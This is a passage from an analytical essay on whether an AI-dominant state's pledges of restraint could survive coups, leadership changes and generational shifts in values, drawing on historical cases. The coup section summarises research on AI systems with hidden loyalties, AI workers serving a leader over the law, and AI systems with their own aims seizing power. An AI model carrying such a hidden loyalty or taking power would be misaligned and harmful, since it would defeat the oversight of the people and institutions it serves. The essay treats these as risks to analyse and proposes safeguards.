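Either new leaders or China's greater power could explain why Beijing tightened its control over Hong Kong. Hu Jintao led China when Beijing let the 2003 security bill fall, and most of the tightening came after Xi took over in 2012. Xi also tightened control over lawyers, universities and companies on the mainland, where Hong Kong's bargaining power was irrelevant. This suggests that the change of leader mattered. But the security law would have been much riskier for Beijing in 1997, when China had yet to join the World Trade Organization and relied more on Hong Kong for money and trade. Deng Xiaoping, who designed the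 arrangement, had also warned in 1987 that Beijing would have to intervene if people turned Hong Kong into a base for opposing the mainland. So the pledge had an exception from the start, and only Beijing could decide when it applied.

Macau is a partial comparison. China made Portugal a similar fifty-year promise about the city, which had the same leaders in Beijing and even less economic weight than Hong Kong. Macau passed its own security law in 2009 and had no mass protests, and Beijing did not impose one on it in 2020. Xi's aims and China's strength were therefore not enough without a challenge to Beijing's control. The most plausible account is that Hong Kong's protests prompted the 2020 law there, China's growing power reduced the harm it would suffer from imposing it, and Xi was more willing than Hu to accept the harm that remained. A single case is not enough to tell how much each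 contributed. But an AI pledge to a small neighbour would face all three dangers at once, and the neighbour's protests might persuade the leading state to use its power.

### A coup that needs fewer people

A coup in China or any other state with AI dominance would give the plotters far more power than one in Niger. AI might also make such a coup easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. In their summary, *AI-enabled coups*, they note that even dictators now need soldiers and civil servants, whom AI could replace.

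Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders might deploy AI workers that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into a system that others believe is neutral, and it could persist when the armed forces adopt that system. Or a few people might have sole access to AI so capable that nobody else in the country could resist them. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. That would be a change from the period between 1950 and 2020, when Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026), in *Coup leaders*, found that soldiers led most coups, with high-ranking officers the largest group.

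The need for accomplices is one reason why coups are rare. *Coups and regimes* treats a coup as a gamble in which a plotter goes ahead only if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *B* the gain from winning and *C* the loss from failing. If *B* and *C* are equal, *p* must be more than a half. Suppose that a plot succeeds if it stays secret, and that each recruit has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away (the numbers are invented). With 100 recruits, *p* is 0.98 to the power of 100, or 13 per cent, so the plotter stays at home. With 30 recruits it is 55 per cent, and the coup goes ahead.

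AI dominance would also raise *B*, because the winner would gain power over other countries too. If *B* were four times *C*, a 20 per cent chance of success would be enough, and the plotter could risk involving up to 79 people. Either dominance or automation alone would therefore make a coup more tempting.

Whoever seized the systems would inherit the state's dominance and, under the rule Taft applied, its legal promises. But the pledge would lose its defenders at home. Opposition parties could not punish a breach if there were no more elections, and courts and inspectors would have nobody to enforce their decisions. A ruler who needed few people to take power would also need few to keep it, so there might be nobody to influence even with the kind of payment that ties Egypt's generals to their treaty.

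The scenario has several weak points. Machines would have to replace a large part of the armed forces before a plotter could do without soldiers, and AI advice alone would not be enough to hold a capital city. Other people in the country would have AI too, and sole access would be hard to get and keep because the gaps Amodei described between the leading American companies are narrow. A short lead might still be enough if progress sped up sharply.

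A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a coup would make it much easier for AI systems with aims of their own to take power, because the plotter could not easily use people to control them. That risk might deter a careful plotter. But if the AI systems did take power, other countries could be worse off, since they would face a dominant power that had never made a promise to anyone.

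AI could also prevent military coups. A government that can search every officer's messages will find plots sooner, so AI may make it harder for officers to seize power and easier for a president to take more. The main danger to a pledge would then come from a sitting leader who uses AI to remove the remaining limits on their power, as some of the presidents in Versteeg's study did with amendments and friendly judges. Powell and Thyne's count of coups would miss many such cases because it includes only attempts to unseat the executive.

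Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and share their most advanced models with several institutions. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, strengthen oversight of the leading projects and buy critical systems from more than one independent supplier. A military that relied on several suppliers would be harder to take over through a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems.

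Some of these measures conflict with other ways to protect a pledge. An independent authority with sole custody of a model's weights would be an obvious target for a coup, even if several people each held part of the key. Sharing models more widely would lower that risk but give foreign spies and criminals more chances to steal them.

Governments have a selfish reason to adopt such safeguards, since a president has as much to fear from a disloyal general or AI company as other countries do. That makes the safeguards more credible than a promise of restraint abroad. They offer less protection against the president, who may be able to exempt the executive from the rules. They also would not stop a lawful government from ordering its AI to influence a neighbour's election, unless the AI had been instructed to treat that as an abuse of power too.

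## Do pledges survive a change of values between generations?

A pledge meant to last for decades must outlast many of the voters who supported it, so its survival depends partly on how the public's values change. If their children believe something else, the pledge can fail without a coup or a sudden change of government.

### How a public changes its mind

Public opinion changes when adults change their views, and also when older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement, a cohort being the people born in the same period.

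At recent American death rates, someone who turns 18 can expect to live about another 60 years. If the same number of people come of age each year, about 33 per cent of the adults alive in 20 years will be people who are too young to vote today. After 40 years the share will be about 64 per cent. Using the actual ages of American adults gives similar figures. Older people vote more, so turnover among voters is slower.

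Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 per cent of today's adults support an AI pledge, 40 per cent of each new cohort supports it, and nobody changes their mind. Support falls to 53 per cent after 20 years and 47 per cent after 40. The pledge loses its majority in about the thirty-first year, without any single event causing the loss.

The assumption that nobody changes their mind has some support. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, that the same people answered three times over four years. If people change their views for good, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, but if they waver around settled views, both earlier answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey found no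 sign of lasting change on 75 of the questions.

On other questions they found very little lasting change. For example, the survey asked 2,259 people whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to have a legal abortion, and 257 of them changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 were only wavering, about half of them, or 129, should have repeated the new answer in the third interview. 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. No question showed lasting change in more than 5 per cent of people. Lasting change was somewhat more common among the young.

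Four years is a short time. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the sociologist Lersch challenged the result using surveys that followed some people for up to 36 years, and found lasting change on most questions. But in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out that the average change was tiny, about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. In their own analysis of 609 questions from five countries, change during the surveys accounted for less than a tenth of the lasting differences between people.

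Since adults change their views so little, much of the change in public opinion comes from younger cohorts replacing older ones. Hout (2022), in *America’s Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, compared 283 measures of American attitudes and behaviour between 1972 and 2018. For 195 of them, the differences between cohorts were larger than the changes within cohorts. The Economist's *Talkin’ ’bout my generation* reports that 42 per cent of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries in 1972, but only a quarter did 47 years later. Each cohort's views had barely moved over that time, but the people born before 1928, who most favoured a ban, had died, and younger people who opposed it had replaced them.

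Views on foreign affairs may change differently. In Hout's data, opinions on defence spending changed more within cohorts than between them, probably because people respond to wars and threats. Support for gay marriage changed about equally within and between cohorts. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, studied 56 questions in eight countries and found that cohort replacement explained more of the change on sensitive subjects. They suggest that people seldom discuss these subjects and so have few occasions to reconsider their views. An AI pledge that voters saw as ordinary foreign policy could therefore lose support in a single crisis. A pledge that touched on religion or national identity would probably lose support more slowly, as new generations of voters replaced older ones.

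Slanted school lessons are also a worse kind of breach, because what pupils learn early in life may affect them for the next sixty years.

### May one generation bind the next?

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and what it produces only while they live. If a man could burden his land with debts forever, he could spend the income of later generations, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same was true of a whole society. Using a French table of deaths, he calculated that half of the people over 21 at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months. After that, the people who had agreed to a law would no longer be a majority. He concluded that every law and constitution expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it any longer is "an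 act of force, and not of right". At today's American death rates, the same calculation gives about 30 years.

Jefferson expected the objection that a new generation can simply repeal laws it dislikes. He answered that repeal is harder than it looks because representation is unequal, factions take over assemblies, and bribery corrupts them, so a law can survive long after most people have stopped wanting it.

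Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that the living inherit improvements as well as burdens, and owe something for them. A debt that paid for resisting a conquest, for example, benefits people not yet born. He asked only that the burdens a generation leaves not exceed the benefits. He also feared that a constitution with an expiry date would lose the respect that comes with age and encourage factions, and that it might leave a period with no government. He thought people could consent tacitly, by not objecting.

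Both positions have modern defenders. The law professor Ilan Wurman discusses Madison's reply in the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, which treats the US Constitution as an improvement that puts the living in debt. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron is closer to Jefferson. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he objected to comparing entrenched rights with a person's precautions against temptation. He argued that people disagree sincerely about rights, so entrenching one view lets the winners of an old argument stop others from reopening it.

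A pledge not to use AI to dominate other countries is easier to defend than most promises that bind later generations. Jefferson objected that the dead take what belongs to the living, but this pledge takes away only a power over foreigners that the living had no right to. If the pledge also prevented a war, it resembles Madison's example of a debt taken on to resist a conquest, which benefits later generations too. The pledge is harder to defend where it forbids something a later generation might reasonably want to do, such as using AI to stop a foreign government from starving its people.

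Whether a later generation accepts these arguments affects how long the pledge lasts. Officials will resist a president who wants to break a promise they think is legitimate, but will help if they see it as an earlier generation's mistake. Jefferson's method would let each generation make the promise its own by voting on it, but any vote could end it. If a pledge came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 90 per cent chance of passing each time, the risk that it had failed would be 19 per cent after two votes and 27 per cent after three. A rival that accepted a risk of at most 20 per cent, the limit used earlier, would accept only two votes. Under Madison's tacit consent, the pledge would continue unless someone assembled a majority against it. It should therefore last longer, but fewer people may feel that it is theirs.

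### Japan kept the words and changed their meaning

American occupation officials drafted most of Japan's constitution in about a week in February 1946. In Article 9, Japan renounces war and promises never to maintain "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential". Despite the article's undemocratic origin, Japan has not amended it since it took effect in 1947.

The meaning of Article 9 of Japan's constitution changed early. After the Korean War began in 1950, the occupation authorities told Japan to create an armed police reserve, which became the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. Japanese governments reasoned that the minimum force needed for self-defence was not the "war potential" that the article bans. For decades, they also held that Article 9 did not let Japan fight to defend another country.

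Prime Minister Shinzo Abe wanted to amend Article 9 of Japan's constitution but chose the easier method of reinterpreting it. In 2013 he put a diplomat who favoured a looser reading in charge of the office that advises the cabinet on constitutional questions. On 1 July 2014 the cabinet declared that Japan could help a close partner under attack if the attack also threatened Japan's own survival. Parliament passed laws to put this into practice in September 2015, despite large protests and the objections of most constitutional scholars. In 2022 the government went further by deciding to acquire missiles that could strike bases in enemy territory.

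The push to change the text has since grown stronger. In June, Ryall's *Japan prepares to drop its pacifist mask as the right rises* (2026) reported that a right-wing supermajority in parliament was opening the way to an amendment. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's party, the LDP, wants to add an explicit mention of the Self-Defense Forces to Article 9. *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026), from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quotes LDP lawmaker Tsuneo Kitamura, who called it "extremely abnormal" that nobody had ever consulted the Japanese people about revision, a view Jefferson would have shared. Xinhua also reported that about 14,000 people rallied outside parliament on 3 November to defend the constitution, 80 years after its promulgation. Takaichi wants a proposal "in sight" by early 2027, but Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain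 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) described the outcome as still open.

The meaning of Japan's Article 9 has changed mostly in response to threats, first from the Korean War and later from North Korea's missiles and China's growing navy. Values help explain why the text survived. Nearly nine in ten Japanese people were born after the Second World War, so Article 9 has outlasted most of the generation that remembered why the country wanted it. Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, notes that voters broadly support the military build-up but do not share the ruling party's view that Article 9 needs amending. American protection also made restraint easier.

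Article 9 of Japan's constitution restrained the country, which kept its defence budget near 1 per cent of national income for decades and has not killed anyone in combat since 1945. But successive governments reinterpreted the article without changing its text, so a foreign government that checked only the wording would have missed almost all of the change, and the same could be true of an AI pledge.

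### Sweden changed its mind within months

Sweden last fought a war in 1814 and then stayed out of military alliances for about two centuries. No treaty or constitutional clause required this. Neutrality lasted because it seemed to work and because Swedes came to see it as part of their national identity. Governments did not always follow it in practice: they let German troops cross Swedish territory during the Second World War and secretly prepared to receive Western help during the Cold War.

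In November 2021 Sweden's defence minister, Peter Hultqvist, guaranteed his party that he would not take part in applying to join NATO while he held the post. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following February. In May 2022 the same government applied, with Hultqvist still defence minister, and Sweden became a member in March 2024.

Surveys by the University of Gothenburg's SOM Institute found that Swedish support for joining NATO rose from 29 per cent in 2021 to 64 per cent in 2022. Fewer than 2 per cent of Swedish adults die in a year, so cohort replacement can explain almost none of that rise. Kiley and Vaisey warn that their method does not count shocks that move a whole population in the same direction, and the threat from Russia was such a shock. That threat changed Swedish policy, and Finland's decision to apply at the same time made it harder for Sweden to stay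 out alone.

There was little sign that Swedes' deeper aims had changed. They still wanted to avoid war, but now thought an alliance was the better way to do so.

### Treaties with a country that grew

The United States' treaties with Native American nations are a closer match for an AI pledge than the cases of Sweden and Japan. The United States became far stronger than the nations it made promises to, whereas Sweden and Japan were weaker than the powers they worried about.

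In 1778, during its war of independence, the United States signed a treaty with the Delaware nation because American troops needed to cross Delaware land to attack British posts. The United States ratified more than 360 treaties with Native nations over the next 90 years. By 1871 the government no longer needed such allies, and Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations.

The Treaty of Medicine Lodge in 1867 reserved land for the Kiowa and Comanche in what is now Oklahoma and made any later sale of that land invalid without the signatures of three quarters of the adult men. In 1892 federal commissioners produced an agreement to break up the reservation. Many Kiowa said the commissioners had misled them, and the Interior Department itself reported that there were too few signatures. Congress approved a revised version anyway in 1900, and settlers moved in the following year.

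Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, but in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override a treaty with a Native nation and that courts had to presume Congress had acted in good faith. The three-quarters rule was as strict as many constitutional safeguards, but only the United States, which wanted the land, could enforce it.

The United States broke its pledges to Native Americans mainly because it had the power to. The 1900 census counted 76 million people in the country, of whom only about 237,000 were Native American. Values also played a part, but the motive was not always open greed. Many reformers sincerely believed that private farms and English-language schools would improve Native Americans' lives, and government boarding schools punished children for speaking their own languages. The leaders of a dominant state that imposed its values through AI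 might also believe they were helping.

Later generations repaired some of the damage. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled Native nations in Washington State to up to half of the fish that could be caught in their traditional waters. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the Creek Nation's reservation still existed in law because Congress had never clearly abolished it. But the Court repeated that Congress has the power to break its treaties, and the Kiowa and Comanche did not get their reservation back. A change of values can revive a promise that an earlier generation broke, but this may happen a century later, after the people who relied on it have died.

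### If AI could stop values from changing

Such repairs are possible because the people who break a promise eventually die. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could end this pattern. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and think people could use it to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

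They first argue that later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about a new problem, but an AI trained to understand the drafters' aims in detail could answer directly. Its keepers could also store many copies and follow the majority. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption and the copies fail independently, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 per cent.

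An AI's values might still drift as it learned about the world. To prevent this, an institution could restart an untouched copy for each important decision, tell it only what it needed to know, and let several copies with different briefings debate the answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also consider what brought down past governments. AI workers would not age or join a coup, and a government with uncontested dominance could keep foreign enemies and rebels too weak to threaten it.

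In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes a dominant government that trains an AI to enforce a constitution and makes every military and police system obey it. Reloading the original AI to check on later versions would be like bringing back Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could verify that all the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty.

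MacAskill also thinks a government could become permanent in steps. Leaders secure for ten years could use that time to become secure for another twenty, and then for forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". People could also design their successors, by choosing the preferences of new AI systems and perhaps one day of their own children. New generations would then replace old ones without a change in values.

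This would shorten the time that an AI pledge has to depend on ordinary politics. The rival in the earlier examples could tolerate four successions, or 16 years, which might be long enough if an AI could enforce the pledge after that. But whoever governs in the sixteenth year decides what the AI will enforce. If that government breaks the pledge and makes its rule over other countries permanent, no later election or generation will undo that rule. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that an AI-enforced agreement could continue even after both sides regretted it.

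### Reasons to doubt it, and to fear it

The claim is about what would be feasible, and Finnveden and his co-authors are more confident in some parts of it than others. They consider the argument about storing values solid, but nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen set of values. Patell and Guest expect that keeping those values intact as each generation of AI helps build the next will be even harder. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that few people might want an institution they could never change, and that institutions willing to keep thinking about ethics might end up with similar values wherever they started.

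Evidence on whether longer lives would preserve policies is mixed. The same paper cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites the researcher Anders Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, since most lose power in other ways.

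The government would also need to be dominant. If it still faced nuclear-armed rivals, it could not count on stopping outsiders from disrupting its plans, and Fearon's argument suggests that such rivals would be very hard to disarm. An enforced treaty between equals would avoid that problem but would require inspecting every military AI system on both sides.

Permanence could also preserve mistakes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that AI systems built around the values of 2026 would, by 2050, be working against what people then wanted. Jefferson's objection applies more strongly here than it did to any paper constitution. In 1972, according to Kiley and Vaisey, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the question was dropped from the survey. MacAskill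 shares the concern and suggests that moral progress may depend on new people growing up without their views fixed in advance.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist every kind of change except a few that its founders approve of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would answer much of Jefferson's complaint at home, but it would not protect foreigners, because a vote in the leading state is one of the things they fear. An AI pledge would need to require the consent of the countries it protects before anyone could loosen it. The Kiowa and Comanche had a clause like that in 1867, but nothing enforced it against the government in 1903. An AI could enforce such a clause against its own government if that government had installed the AI while it still needed other countries' trust.
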